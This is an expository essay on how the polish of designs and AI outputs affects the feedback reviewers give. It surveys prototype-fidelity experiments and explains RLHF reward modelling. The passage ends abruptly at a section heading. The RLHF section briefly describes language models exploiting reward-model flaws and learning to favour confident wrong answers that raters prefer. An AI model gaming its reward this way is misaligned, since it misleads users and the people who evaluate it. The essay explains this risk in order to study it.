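# How the Polish of AI Outputs Affects the Feedback People Give

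## Presentation fidelity and the ways people give feedback on AI

Presentation fidelity is the degree to which a piece of work looks and reads like a finished product, whatever the quality of its content. Designers have long discussed it in connection with prototypes, the preliminary versions of a design that they make to learn something or get feedback. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because AI systems produce text, code and screen designs that look finished from the first draft, and developers use people's judgements of that output to train and test the systems.

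Suppose a sign-up form for a free trial requires a payment card on its first page, so nobody without a card can continue. A designer could show the form as a pencil sketch or as a finished screen in the company's colours with every field aligned, and both versions would have the same flaw. Now suppose somebody asks an AI system whether a price that rises by 20 per cent and then falls by 20 per cent ends up where it started. One wrong answer reads "+20 then -20, cancels, same price". Another has a heading, two numbered steps and a conclusion in bold that the price returns exactly to its original level. The two answers are equally wrong, because a price of 100 would rise to 120 and then fall to 96. The questions are whether people respond differently to the polished version in each case, and what happens when an AI system learns from their responses.

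### What the term covers

Polish, or high presentation fidelity, means clean layout, fluent prose and a confident tone. "Fidelity" by itself is used in different ways. *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?* (Feng, Coppock and McDonald, 2023) uses it for a prototype's resemblance to the completed product, while *Early Stage (lo-fi & med-fi) Prototyping* (Landay, 2025), a lecture for a Stanford design course, uses it for the level of detail. *What Do Prototypes Prototype?* (Houde and Hill, 1997) had separated the two, using "resolution" for the amount of detail and "fidelity" for closeness to the eventual design. But a chatbot's answer usually has no eventual design, since the first version is the one the user gets. Presentation fidelity therefore means resemblance to a finished product of the relevant kind, which a reader can judge from the surface alone.

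It is easy to confuse with completeness and interactivity. McCurdy, Connors and colleagues (2006), in *Breaking the Fidelity Barrier*, who designed planning software for Mars rovers at NASA's Ames Research Center, complained that a single scale from low to high fidelity lumps together things that designers can vary independently. They listed five:

- how refined the prototype looks
- how many of the product's features it covers
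- how far it works any one feature through
- how richly it responds to the user
- how closely its sample data resemble real data

Their own prototype used the same input data as the planned software and similar logic, but they deliberately kept its look rough. The reverse is a pixel-accurate mock-up of one or two screens that does nothing when clicked. AI tools have made rough but working prototypes easier to build. In *PromptInfuser*, Petridis, Terry and Cai (2023) gave 14 professional designers a tool that connects a simple mock-up to a language model, so that a button on a plain drawing of a music app returns real recommendations.

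Correctness is not one of the five. The sign-up form could score high on all five, with perfect visuals, every page in place and real customer records, and still prevent everyone without a card from signing up.

### Depth and validity of feedback

A reviewer is anyone who inspects work and responds to it. A surface comment concerns details of appearance or wording, such as the shade of a button on a form, and leaves the underlying plan untouched. A structural comment concerns purpose, organisation, reasoning or missing parts, such as whether the form should exist. Depth of feedback is how far it goes beyond surface details to structure and purpose. Validity of feedback is how well a judgement matches the real quality or correctness of the work, which somebody has to establish independently of the reviewer.

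A comment's depth does not determine its quality. Suppose a reviewer tells the designer to drop the e-mail field because the service has no use for an address. This comment is deep because it concerns what the form is for, but it is mistaken if the service sends password resets to that address. Another reviewer points out that the grey hint text is too faint to read on white. This comment is shallow but correct, and it matters for a user with poor eyesight. So when a design experiment finds that rough sketches draw more structural comments, it has measured depth, and only a separate check would show whether the comments were any good.

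Agreement among reviewers does not show that their feedback is valid either. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and draws from them seven qualities of good feedback. It treats freedom from bias as separate from precision, which covers both accuracy and consistency. If ten people all accept the tidy wrong answer about the price, their judgements are consistent but invalid. The paper also concedes that a true standard may not exist for some tasks where people can judge an output only by taste. Validity is easiest to study where somebody can check the answer, as with arithmetic, code or matters of fact, and much harder to establish for a poem.

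### The forms that feedback takes

People who judge AI output for a living rarely write critiques like the ones above. Raters are reviewers whose scores or choices developers use to train or evaluate a model. The response format determines how much of their judgement is recorded.

In chat products, one of the most common forms of feedback is a thumbs up or down under a reply. It records whether a user was pleased, but not why, and few people use it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined an AI chat tool for software developers and found thumbs on about 200 turns, or 0.6 per cent, spread over 2 per cent of conversations. *UXBench* (2026) sampled 400,000 turns at random and also found likes and dislikes extremely sparse. The missing ratings are unlikely to be random. A user who believes a polished but wrong answer has no reason to press thumbs down, so thumbs are presumably least likely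 to catch the errors that polish hides best.

A score rates an output on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives a simple five-point version in which 5 stands for "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and 2 for "partially correct but confusing or incomplete". Because this scale combines correctness and clarity in one number, someone who later reads a 2 can't tell which of them lowered the score. Raters also use scales differently, so the same answer can get a 4 from one person and a 3 from another.

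A preference comparison avoids that last problem. The rater sees two outputs and picks the better one, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the method's popularity to an assumption that people find this easier than giving absolute scores. The choice shows which output the rater preferred, but not why, and usually not by how much. Lambert recounts that Anthropic, in its early work, asked raters for their strength of preference on an eight-point scale and then reduced each rating to a binary choice for training. The choice also doesn't show whether either output was good, since the chosen one is often merely better than the alternative. Both answers about the price are wrong, so a rater who has to choose between them might sensibly pick the one that is easier to read.

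Raters can instead mark errors in a word, a sentence or a step of an argument. For mathematical solutions, for instance, annotators label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Marks show where a fault is, but give little indication of how much it matters to the whole. They also work poorly for omissions, because raters can't underline something missing from the form, such as the route for people without a card.

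Free-form comments preserve the reasons behind a rater's judgment. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the field, cites a finding that comments take raters only about three times as long as comparisons and contain far more detail. But developers have no straightforward way to use prose in a training procedure built around numbers. Remarks that users make in the middle of a chat are even messier. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on such remarks improved scores on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, but not on a harder benchmark.

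Red-team reports record deliberate attempts to find harmful or faulty behaviour in an AI system before others encounter it. A typical report contains the prompts a tester used and the bad output that resulted. Developers can act on such cases directly. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes a method in which a model critiques and revises the bad outputs against a written set of principles. A report shows that a failure is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would run into it, and it leaves out whatever the testers did not think to try or did not recognise as a failure.

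The depth of feedback can be measured only in comments and reports, and to some extent in marked errors. Thumbs ratings, scores and comparisons are just clicks, so for them the question is whether polish affects their validity.

### How comparisons train a model

Lambert describes the basic procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They then collect comparisons showing which outputs people prefer, and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an output. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

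The reward model gives each output a single number. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two answers to the same question. The usual formula, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired choices, makes the chance that a person prefers A to B the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead to about 88 per cent. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

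To fit the scores, the training program computes a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, for each pair that a rater has judged. The penalty is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below. The program adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty across all the pairs.

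After that, the raters' work is done. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that without it, the language model can exploit flaws in the reward model and produce gibberish that scores well.

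Truth appears nowhere in the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the point plainly: preference data are judgements made under instructions and time pressure, and a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. If raters pick the confident version often enough, the reward model with the lowest penalty will be one that scores confidence highly. (Researchers who want to estimate the pull of style add a term for it to this same formula.)

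However, some effects of style on feedback are legitimate. People have good reason to choose a readable answer over an unreadable one, and Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. RLHF is only one part of current training. In mathematics and code, developers can reward answers that a program has verified, and AI systems now supply some of the comparisons that people once made. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows the exact balance, but Lambert's November 2026 edition reports that these laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

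### What polish used to cost

In design work, polish took time. Feng and colleagues list high effort and slow iteration among the marks of a high-fidelity prototype, and Landay warns students that specifying details takes up a designer's time. A team was unlikely to put that time into an idea it expected to throw away, so a finished look was some evidence that the work was settled. Reviewers who commented on colours, fonts and alignment, as Landay tells students to expect, were drawing a reasonable but unreliable inference. Houde and Hill pointed out that a team might build a finished-looking model early on, for market research, and a rough one much later, to keep a user test focused on overall structure.

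Language models can produce polished text with almost no effort from the user. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which considers research done largely by AI agents, uses the phrase "polished mediocrity" for hastily conceived studies with thin findings that read as confidently as real contributions, leaving reviewers without the hints about effort that rough drafts used to give. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies signalling theory to written messages between people and similarly concludes that generative AI may greatly reduce both the effort that writing appears to take and its credibility as a signal about the writer.

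*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) expresses the concern as a mathematical model of academic journals. In the model, good writing moderately impresses reviewers, whose habits never change. This does little harm while polish is hard to produce, but once polish becomes easier than a certain threshold, the journal goes from doing good to doing harm. This result is a theorem that depends on the model's assumptions, and under some assumptions the journal stays beneficial however easy polish becomes. If polish takes none of an author's time, it no longer draws effort away from the substance, and the remaining loss is the waste from everyone competing on polish and nobody gaining.

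Applied to AI outputs, the argument implies that feedback could become less valid even if reviewers are as careful as before. Roughness also stops being informative, because an AI system could produce the scrappy notes about the price or the formatted reply with equally little effort, and a reader couldn't judge from either style how far to trust the arithmetic.

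## Experiments comparing rough and polished designs

Researchers who test the designers' rule about polish usually start from the experience of one designer, Yin Yin Wong. In her conference talk *Rough and ready prototypes* (1992), she described showing colleagues and clients a working prototype with a formal look. They commented on details such as colour and font, although she wanted to hear about the overall design and what the system did. According to Yeung, Plimmer and colleagues in *Effect of Fidelity in Diagram Presentation* (2008), which also reports their own experiment on the question, she began converting her computer-made prototypes back into paper sketches to get the comments she needed. Wong's account is an anecdote, so it can't separate the effect of a sketch from other differences between meetings, such as colleagues having already commented on the fonts.

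The rule spread well before there was much evidence for it. In *Justifying Rough Sketches* (1998), from the interface design web column AskTog, a correspondent reported finding only one formal study supporting it, a survey of 54 architects. Lecturers still teach the rule to computer science students, for instance in SIUE's *CS321 Lecture 16 Paper Prototyping*. About a dozen experiments now bear on it, and their results conflict.

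### Two early studies in favour

In *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*, Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996) surveyed about 150 architects and architecture students in Germany. They had written software that turns a computer model into something like a pencil drawing, and they wanted to know whether architects had any use for it. The questionnaire came with three pictures of one student design: an exact line plot, a shaded image and the imitation pencil sketch. All three were made from the same geometric model, so only the rendering differed, which is a stronger control than many later studies had.

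Respondents had to say how they would change the design. They could describe a change in words, point at the picture, draw on a separate sheet, or draw on the picture itself. For the sketch, 69 per cent said they would draw on the picture, compared with 33 per cent for the shaded image. The other three methods were about equally common for both images.

Only 54 people returned the questionnaire, a response rate of 36 per cent. The two percentages cover only the two-thirds of them who regularly used computer-aided design (CAD) software, so they represent roughly 25 and 12 people. These respondents were also describing what they would do, and nobody observed their actual behaviour. More than half of the CAD users would show a client the sketch as a first draft, but only 8 per cent would show it at a final presentation. These architects evidently shared a convention that a sketch means a draft,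 so their answers about drawing on it may reflect professional manners as much as the sketch's effect on a viewer's thinking. The sketch also had a disadvantage, as they rated it less clear and harder to understand than the exact plot.

Eight years later, in *Interacting with Sketched Interface Designs*, Plimmer and Apperley had people make the changes themselves. Six groups of two or three programming students each reviewed two computer forms, one for a book catalogue and one for a credit card application. Each group saw one form as a hand-drawn sketch and the other as a tidy formal diagram. They filled in each form using short scenarios and then altered it. The forms had only eight or nine elements, and the groups made an average of 8.67 changes to the sketch and 6.5 to the formal version.

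Nearly all the changes were improvements, and the few mistakes were all made on the formal designs. For example, each form had a choice between two exclusive options, such as hardback or paperback, which would normally use radio buttons, where only one can be selected. All six groups changed the sketch to use radio buttons, but only four did so on the formal version. One of the other two groups used checkboxes, which would allow a book to be both, and the other left the design unchanged.

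The exact size of the difference is unreliable. Plimmer and Apperley give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.03 to 4.96 changes, which isn't centred on 2.17, the difference between their two averages. A bigger problem is that the groups used a different tool to edit each version. They changed the sketch in Freeform, a pen-based program that the two researchers had developed, and the formal diagram in Visual Basic, a standard programming tool, where they put a lot of effort into lining up and resizing boxes. The Visual Basic exercise took 4.4 minutes longer on average, even though the students already knew that tool and had only just started using Freeform. Either the tidy look or the tool may have led them to make fewer changes. One group sketched the formal design by hand before altering it on the computer, and it was the only group to make as many changes to the formal version as to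 the sketch. That fits either explanation, because sketching by hand gave them both a rough drawing and a different tool.

### An experiment with 22 seeded errors

Yeung and colleagues, a University of Auckland team that included Plimmer, set out to separate the look of a design from the medium that carries it. They made five web forms for entering personal details, each with 58 elements. They then ran each form through software that tidies a drawing by degrees, which gave them five presentations:

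- a hand-drawn form on paper
- a hand-drawn form on a tablet computer
- a tablet version with lines a third of the way to perfectly regular, some elements aligned, and a uniform handwriting font
- a tablet version with lines two-thirds of the way there, more elements aligned, and a plain typeface
- a tablet version with perfectly regular lines, everything aligned, and text in Times New Roman

Each of 30 students worked through all five presentations, with a different form each time and up to 12 minutes per form. A scenario and a list of requirements explained each form's purpose, and the students could change as much as they liked to make the form suit it. On the tablet they could only draw, erase and move things, so they couldn't spend time choosing fonts, as designers do in ordinary drawing software.

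The researchers had also planted 22 functional errors in each form by deliberately breaking design guidelines. Faults planted this way are called seeded errors, and they let researchers count how many reviewers find each one. A count of changes alone is ambiguous, because a reviewer may make many changes for no good reason, or none because the form is already good. Since the researchers knew which 22 faults a perfect reviewer would correct, they could measure the validity of each review as well as its length. They also counted all changes, and separately those that followed recognised design guidelines.

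All three counts fell as polish rose. For seeded errors, the decline was nearly linear across the five presentations and consistent from person to person. The test statistic for the linear trend ($F = 92.7$ with 30 participants) implies that the average decline was about 1.8 times its standard deviation across participants ($\sqrt{92.7/30} \approx 1.76$), so very few can have corrected more errors as polish rose. On the tablet, no single step up in tidiness significantly changed the number of errors corrected, but students corrected significantly fewer on the fully polished form than on the two roughest tablet versions.

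The only significant difference between adjacent versions was between the paper drawing and the hand-drawn tablet version, and it had nothing to do with polish. Students corrected 2.37 more errors on paper, about a tenth of the 22. None of them had used a tablet PC before, and they had to switch modes between drawing and erasing, which a pen on paper doesn't require. Yeung and colleagues think inexperience is the less likely cause, because students didn't seem to improve with practice during the session, and suspect that even a very simple computer interface distracts people. Either way, comparing a pencil sketch on paper with a finished design on a screen will overstate the effect of polish, because part of the difference comes from the screen.

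The results also call for caution because the researchers recorded only changes, so they couldn't distinguish a student who missed an error from one who saw it and left it alone. Freehand corrections look natural on a hand-drawn form but out of place on one set in Times New Roman, which may have made some students hold back. In that case, the polished version would still have produced worse feedback, but because students were reluctant to mark it rather than because they missed the errors.

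The other reason is that the five forms may not have been equally hard. Yeung and colleagues gave every form the same purpose, the same number and order of elements, and the same number and types of errors. When they checked whether the forms were equivalent, they found differences that they concede may have confounded the results. They had prepared every form at every level of polish, 25 versions in all, so a difficult form needn't always have appeared at the same level. Unequal forms alone seem unlikely to have produced such a regular decline, though they could have made it look steeper or shallower than it really is. Only half of the students had any experience designing interfaces, and it would be useful to know whether that half was less affected.

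### What reviewers prefer

After the experiment, the students ranked the five presentations by how much they had enjoyed working on them. Seventeen of the 30 put the fully polished version first, and 20 put the hand-drawn tablet version last. The paper drawing, on which they had corrected the most errors, most often ranked fourth.

Asked for their reasons, 21 students mentioned appearance and 11 mentioned the effort needed to improve the design. The second reason is questionable because a form seems to need little work if you haven't noticed what is wrong with it. Students may therefore have liked the polished version partly because they missed its errors.

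Other researchers have found a similar preference for polish. Yeung and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Coyette and colleagues in which people drew interfaces with a tool that tidied their strokes to one of three levels. Almost all of them strongly preferred the tidier two, but the study didn't measure how well they designed. *Paper Prototypes Work as Well as Software Prototypes* (Bailey, 2005), a US government newsletter article, summarises a 2003 experiment by Sefelin and colleagues in which each person tried a paper prototype and a computer prototype with identical functions. Ninety-two per cent preferred working with the computer version, but the two kinds drew criticism of essentially the same quantity and quality. People's preferences didn't show which version got the better review in either this experiment, where the reviews were about equally good, or the Auckland one, where reviewers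 did worst on the version they preferred.

*The effects of prototype medium on usability testing* (2013) found that the more usable people thought an application was, the fewer of its usability problems they detected. This may be because thinking well of an application makes people miss its problems, or because people who encounter few problems consider it more usable.

More polish doesn't always make people like a design more, however. In *The Role of Sketch Finish and Style in User Responses*, Macomber and Yang (2011) paid people on an online marketplace for small tasks to rank four drawings of the same object, which was a cube, a chair or a mobile phone, from least liked (1) to most liked (4). They collected 584 usable responses. The rough sketch came last for every object, and people called it "rushed" and "messy". But the most highly finished image, a computer rendering, never came first.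 Among the shaded drawings, a clean hand sketch ranked highest each time. For the phone, the hand sketch took seven minutes to draw and got an average rank of 3.47. The computer rendering took two hours and got 2.11, statistically no better than the rough sketch's 2.02.

Macomber and Yang present their findings as help for designers who want useful feedback from potential customers. The findings show which drawings people like, but not whether the clean sketches would also get more useful criticism. The Auckland results give reason not to assume that they would.

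### Usability tests find little difference

Much of the evidence against the rule comes from usability tests, in which people carry out tasks with a product while researchers note where they have trouble. *Usability Problem Identification Using Both Low- and High-Fidelity Prototypes* (Virzi, Sokolov and Karis, 1996) reports two such experiments, run at the research laboratories of GTE, an American telephone company. The first tested a pocket-sized electronic encyclopedia. Ten people used the real device, and ten others pressed buttons on a paper drawing of it while an experimenter swapped index cards to imitate the screen. Everyone thought aloud while looking up items such as a map of Afghanistan and the country's literacy rate.

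The researchers found 38 distinct problems. People using the real device ran into an average of 38 per cent of them and people using paper ran into 34 per cent, a difference well within chance. The second experiment tested a telephone service controlled by voice menus. One group called a working system, while an experimenter read the menus aloud to the other group. People using this rough version ran into an average of 46 per cent of 21 problems, compared with 40 per cent for the working system, and the difference was again not significant.

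A designer usually cares about what a whole group of testers will find. If each person has a chance $p$ of meeting any given problem, the share of problems that $n$ people can be expected to find between them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Based on the figures from the first experiment, five people would find about 91 per cent of the problems on the real device and 87 per cent on paper. The formula assumes that all problems are equally easy to run into, but 16 of the 20 people had trouble with a key labelled "YES" that should have said "ENTER", while three other problems each affected only one person. Still, it shows why a small difference per person hardly matters to a team that tests with several people.

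The two groups also tended to meet the same problems. The correlation between the share of people who hit each problem on the device and on paper was a moderate 0.58, and in the telephone experiment it was 0.49. The shares for a particular problem could still differ widely. Nine in ten people had trouble with the encyclopedia's picture search on paper, compared with four in ten on the real device, and the researchers couldn't say whether that was chance. They also point out that nobody can prove two methods exactly equal, but they were convinced enough to stop building working prototypes for usability tests. The telephone prototype had taken more than two months to build.

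Two studies from 1998 found no clear difference between paper and computer prototypes in the usability problems they revealed. Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, reports that Catani and Biers had 30 students search a library catalogue on paper, with screen shots or with an interactive program. The students encountered an average of 24.8, 29.4 and 28.0 problems respectively. The number and severity of the problems did not differ significantly, and the average was lowest for paper, contrary to the rule. Uceta, Dixon and Resnick compared paper and computer versions of a food-ordering system, each containing the same number of usability problems. Both groups found most of the problems, although testing on paper took about 30 per cent longer. That study had only ten participants, so it could have missed quite a large effect.

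In 2002, Walker, Takayama and Landay tested the effects of fidelity and medium separately, using rough and refined versions of online banking sites, each on paper and on a computer. According to a review of eleven prototype studies by MeasuringU, a user experience research firm, the number of usability problems didn't depend on fidelity or medium. People made more comments about the computer versions. The types of problem differed between rough and refined versions, but not between paper and screen. The designers' rule predicts a difference in type, but MeasuringU doesn't say whether the refined versions drew the more superficial comments.

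One experiment in the same review goes against the rule. Nielsen (1990) had evaluators inspect a design for faults instead of using it for a task, and they were more likely to find the major problems in a computer mock-up than in a paper one. Virzi and colleagues give that result little weight because Nielsen gave few details of the procedure and hadn't validated the measure of which problems were major.

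### Comments on videos, charts and padlocks

Bojic, Goulati and colleagues (2011) tested comments directly in *On the effect of visual refinement upon user feedback*. They showed people a video of somebody using a product that didn't yet exist, which looked refined in one version and rough and sketchy in the other. As in the usability tests, the researchers found no significant effect, here on the number or type of comments. They suggested that designers choose between the two styles on practical grounds such as the available resources.

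In *Sketchy Rendering for Information Visualization* (2012), Wood, Isenberg and colleagues got a more mixed result with charts. They wrote software that draws charts with wobbly lines that look hand-drawn, and recruited 52 people for an online study. Some participants saw normal charts and the others saw partly or wholly sketchy versions. In the first four tasks, participants annotated a chart for an imagined purpose, such as a board meeting. In the last, they criticised a network diagram in which the researchers had planted eight main problems, including wrong labels, overlaps and poor structure.

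People made about as many annotations in both conditions, with medians of 7 for sketchy charts and 6 for normal ones. In the last task, 42 per cent of those with the sketchy diagram drew or noted a way to restructure it, compared with 25 per cent of those with the normal one. Both groups pointed out other faults, such as a wrong legend, about equally often. This fits the rule that rough designs get the same amount of feedback but more of it is structural. The difference is small, though. The published percentages imply groups of 24 and 28, so ten people suggested restructuring in one group and seven in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Wood and colleagues call the study exploratory and offer its results as hypotheses for later experiments.

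Their participants did not share the Auckland students' preference for tidy designs. In an open comment box, 29 per cent of those who had seen sketchy charts called the study fun or very interesting, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The novelty of computer-drawn sketchy charts may explain the difference. The sketchy style also made some charts harder to read. In a separate test, people judged the relative sizes of circles less accurately as the outlines got rougher, but there was no such effect for rectangles. A style that encourages people to criticise a chart's layout could therefore also make them misread its data.

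In *Prototyping in Mechatronic Product Development*, Jensen, Nissen and colleagues (2018) made four physical prototypes of an electronic padlock at different levels of fidelity and conducted 66 user interviews, showing one prototype in each. Fidelity affected the feedback, but the effect was nonlinear and somewhat ambiguous. This fits poorly with the idea that feedback improves with every step towards roughness. The irregularity isn't very surprising, because physical prototypes can differ in weight, material and working parts as well as in finish. Pais, Sampaio and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Resolution and Material Selection on a Prototype Assessment*, still describe the research on prototype fidelity as divided.

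### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between using a design and criticising it. Virzi and colleagues recorded a problem whenever somebody took a wrong path, even if that person never noticed. A confusing menu leads people down the wrong path whether it is drawn in pencil or rendered in colour. The Auckland students, however, had to find the errors by looking and then decide to change them. This would explain why polish mattered in Auckland but made so little difference to the number of problems in the tests by Virzi, Catani and Biers, Uceta and Walker.

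Whether people used a design or only criticised it doesn't explain all the results. Plimmer and Apperley's groups filled in the forms before altering them, and polish (or the tool) still made a difference. In the video study, people only watched and commented, and polish made no difference. Nielsen's evaluators also criticised the design without using it, and they did better with the computer version.

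Researchers may also have been counting the wrong thing. The rule is about the kind of comments people make, and a reviewer willing to make seven comments may make seven on either version. Wood and Walker both found equal totals with some difference in kind, which fits this explanation. Bojic and colleagues also compared types of comment but found no difference. Few of these experiments sorted feedback into surface and structural comments, which is odd given how designers state the rule.

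Small samples must account for some of the null results. A comparison between two groups of ten people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. Yeung and colleagues had each student work at every level of polish, which gave their study much more statistical power than dividing its 30 participants into separate groups would have. But the students saw rough and finished versions in a single sitting, and the contrast may have exaggerated their reactions. In the usability tests, the averages don't lean towards rough prototypes, as they should if rough prototypes had a real advantage that was merely too small to reach significance. Polished prototypes were slightly ahead in Virzi's first experiment and slightly behind in the second, and paper had the lowest average in Catani and Biers's study.

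Most of the usability tests compared paper with a working program, so the medium changed along with the look of the design. That also changed whether the design responded by itself, how long the session took, and whether an experimenter sat alongside moving cards and asking questions. These differences could have opposite effects and hide an effect of polish. Auckland's 2.37 errors show that the medium can matter by itself. But Walker and colleagues varied fidelity and medium separately, and neither changed the number of problems, so the medium can't be hiding an effect on that number in every case.

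### How strong the designers' rule is

The rule combines two claims with quite different support. One is that people correct fewer real faults in a design when it looks finished. Yeung and colleagues provide good evidence for this when people review a static form and mark changes on it, and Plimmer and Apperley had similar results in a smaller study. But Plimmer worked on both studies, and both used student participants and sketching software from the researchers' own group. A replication of the seeded-error experiment by an independent team, with professional designers, would add more than another usability test.

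The other claim, the one designers usually repeat, is that polish draws people's attention to colours, fonts and alignment. None of these experiments clearly shows this. The closest support comes from Wong's anecdote, a count of ten people against seven in Wood's study, and a difference of unclear direction in the types of problem in Walker's. Plimmer and Apperley did see students fussing over alignment, but the students were using a tool that encourages it. The video study tested the claim most directly and found no effect. The claim may well be true of client meetings, where Wong noticed the effect and people have reputations and feelings to consider, but these experiments haven't reproduced that situation.

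Showing a rough version is a reasonable default when asking for criticism of a design that people can only look at, but there is little reason to avoid polished prototypes in a test where people carry out tasks. If colleagues look at a finished-looking sign-up form that asks for a payment card on the first page and don't object, their silence is weak evidence that the requirement is fine. Watching someone without a card try to sign up would reveal the flaw whether the form looked rough or polished.

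## Why a finished look changes what reviewers notice and say

Colleagues who raise no objection to the payment card on a polished sign-up form may not have noticed the problem (a missed fault), or may have noticed it and decided not to mention it (withheld criticism). They may also have noticed it but thought it hardly mattered because the rest of the form impressed them. The designer hears nothing in all three cases, so can't tell them apart. The Auckland experiment couldn't distinguish missed faults from withheld criticism either.

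Designers and psychologists have proposed five explanations for how polish affects feedback. All five could apply at once, but they differ in what the reviewer concludes from the finished look, so experiments could in principle distinguish them.

### Finished work looks settled

A reviewer who sees final colours and aligned fields may infer that the team has made its decisions, and that reopening them would be expensive or rude. Such a reviewer still feels comfortable asking for a darker button, but not asking why a free trial needs a payment card. The feedback then consists of surface comments even if the reviewer has noticed the deeper problem. In the survey by Schumann and colleagues, architects who would show a client the sketch first gave a similar reason. They generally said it best shows that a draft is preliminary and doesn't focus on details that nobody has decided yet.

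Finished-looking work is usually closer to completion, so researchers have to separate the effect of how it looks from the effect of its stage of development. In *The fidelity of prototype and testing environment in usability tests*, Uebelbacher (2014) kept the product the same and changed only what people heard about it. Eighty people used a Berlin city guide app on a phone to look up things like the opening hours of the Reichstag. Some heard that it was a prototype, with five months left to fix problems before the launch. Others heard that it was a final product due out within weeks, and that the test would help decide whether to launch it as planned. One concern behind the study was that people might hold back criticism of a product close to launch to avoid disappointing its developers.

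On a single 100-point question about usability, the "final" product scored 71.0 and the "prototype" 60.5. A 19-item usability questionnaire showed no significant difference, and the two groups performed about equally well on most measures. Uebelbacher had predicted higher ratings for the "prototype", because a fully working app should pleasantly surprise anyone expecting an early version, so the suggestion that people were being kind to a nearly finished product came after the result.

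The ratings also contain some evidence against politeness as the explanation. Some participants worked with two people sitting behind them, whom the experimenter had introduced as representatives of the developer. Politeness should have raised ratings most in front of these representatives, but the "final" product scored 69.1 with them present and 72.9 without them. Participants may simply have assumed that a finished product must be better. Uebelbacher also cites a study by Bentley (2000), in which 24 people rated a system more usable if they believed that it was close to release and had already been through usability tests. Previous testing is a sensible reason to expect fewer problems, so those ratings needn't reflect politeness either. Neither study counted criticisms, so we can't tell from them whether participants held any back.

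A settled look is probably not the only reason polish reduces corrections. If it were, telling reviewers that everything is open to change should remove the effect. The Auckland students knew that they could change as much as they liked, and they still corrected fewer errors on the tidier forms, though some of them may have felt reluctant despite the permission.

### Visible details compete for attention

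A finished look may also distract reviewers from deeper faults, even if they infer nothing about the team from it. A finished on-screen form has colours, icons and photographs that a pencil sketch lacks, and a reviewer who spends five minutes on them has five minutes less to consider the form's purpose. The number of comments might stay the same while more of them concern the surface. Unlike someone who is holding back, this reviewer has not noticed the deeper fault and could not name it even in private. If this explanation is right, reviewers should find more of these faults when they have extra time or when they see a neat version with little visual detail.

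Deininger, Daly and colleagues (2017), in *Does Prototype Format Influence Stakeholder Design Input?*, interviewed 45 nurses, midwives, doctors and medical students at a hospital in Ghana about a device that guides the insertion of a contraceptive implant. Each person first saw the device as a sketch, a cardboard mock-up, a computer model or a 3D print. One person who saw the 3D print suggested making it pink or blue, the kind of comment designers complain about. But several people worried that cardboard was the wrong material, even though the interviewers had told them the real device wouldn't be made of it, so rough prototypes can evidently have distracting details too. Only a few people made these remarks, and only about 11 people saw each format first, so the remarks illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

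The tidier Auckland forms had no more elements than the rough ones, so extra detail doesn't explain the results well. The medium may affect attention more. In another of Uebelbacher's experiments, people read more with a paper prototype than with one on a screen, and they did better on a task that depended on reading a short paragraph. This may partly explain why the Auckland students corrected more errors on paper than on a tablet.

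### Viewers fill in the gaps in a sketch

Schumann and colleagues explained their results with an idea from the art historian E. H. Gombrich, who described how people project their experience and expectations onto what they see. For this to happen, a picture needs empty or vague places that can act as a screen, and hints about how to fill them. A pencil sketch has both, whereas a shaded image covers practically the whole area and an exact plot leaves no doubt about where the edges meet. Somebody looking at the sketch therefore imagines part of the building and is more willing to discuss it or draw on it. Schumann and colleagues add that irregular lines take more effort to decipher, which arouses curiosity. They call these explanations rudimentary, and their survey didn't test them.

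To test whether reviewers respond to gaps in a design or to how finished it looks, an experimenter could leave part of a polished rendering blank and draw every detail of a rough sketch. Reviewers should make more suggestions about the rendering if gaps prompt them, and more about the sketch if a finished look signals that decisions are settled.

However, a viewer who fills in a gap may miss a fault. Suppose the pencil version of the sign-up form has an unlabelled box where the card number goes. A viewer might assume it is for an optional discount code and approve the form. Deininger and colleagues suggest that people may have thought they saw things in the sketch that weren't there. The sketch drew the largest share of reasoned answers with design suggestions when interviewers asked whether the device would work, but the smallest share when they asked what people would change. One person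 had no changes to suggest because the device was "just on paper".

Gap-filling might therefore explain why people offer more ideas about a sketch, but it gives little reason to expect them to find more of its faults. It also does not easily explain the Auckland experiment, where the hand-drawn forms included every part that the tidy ones did.

### Easy reading feels like truth

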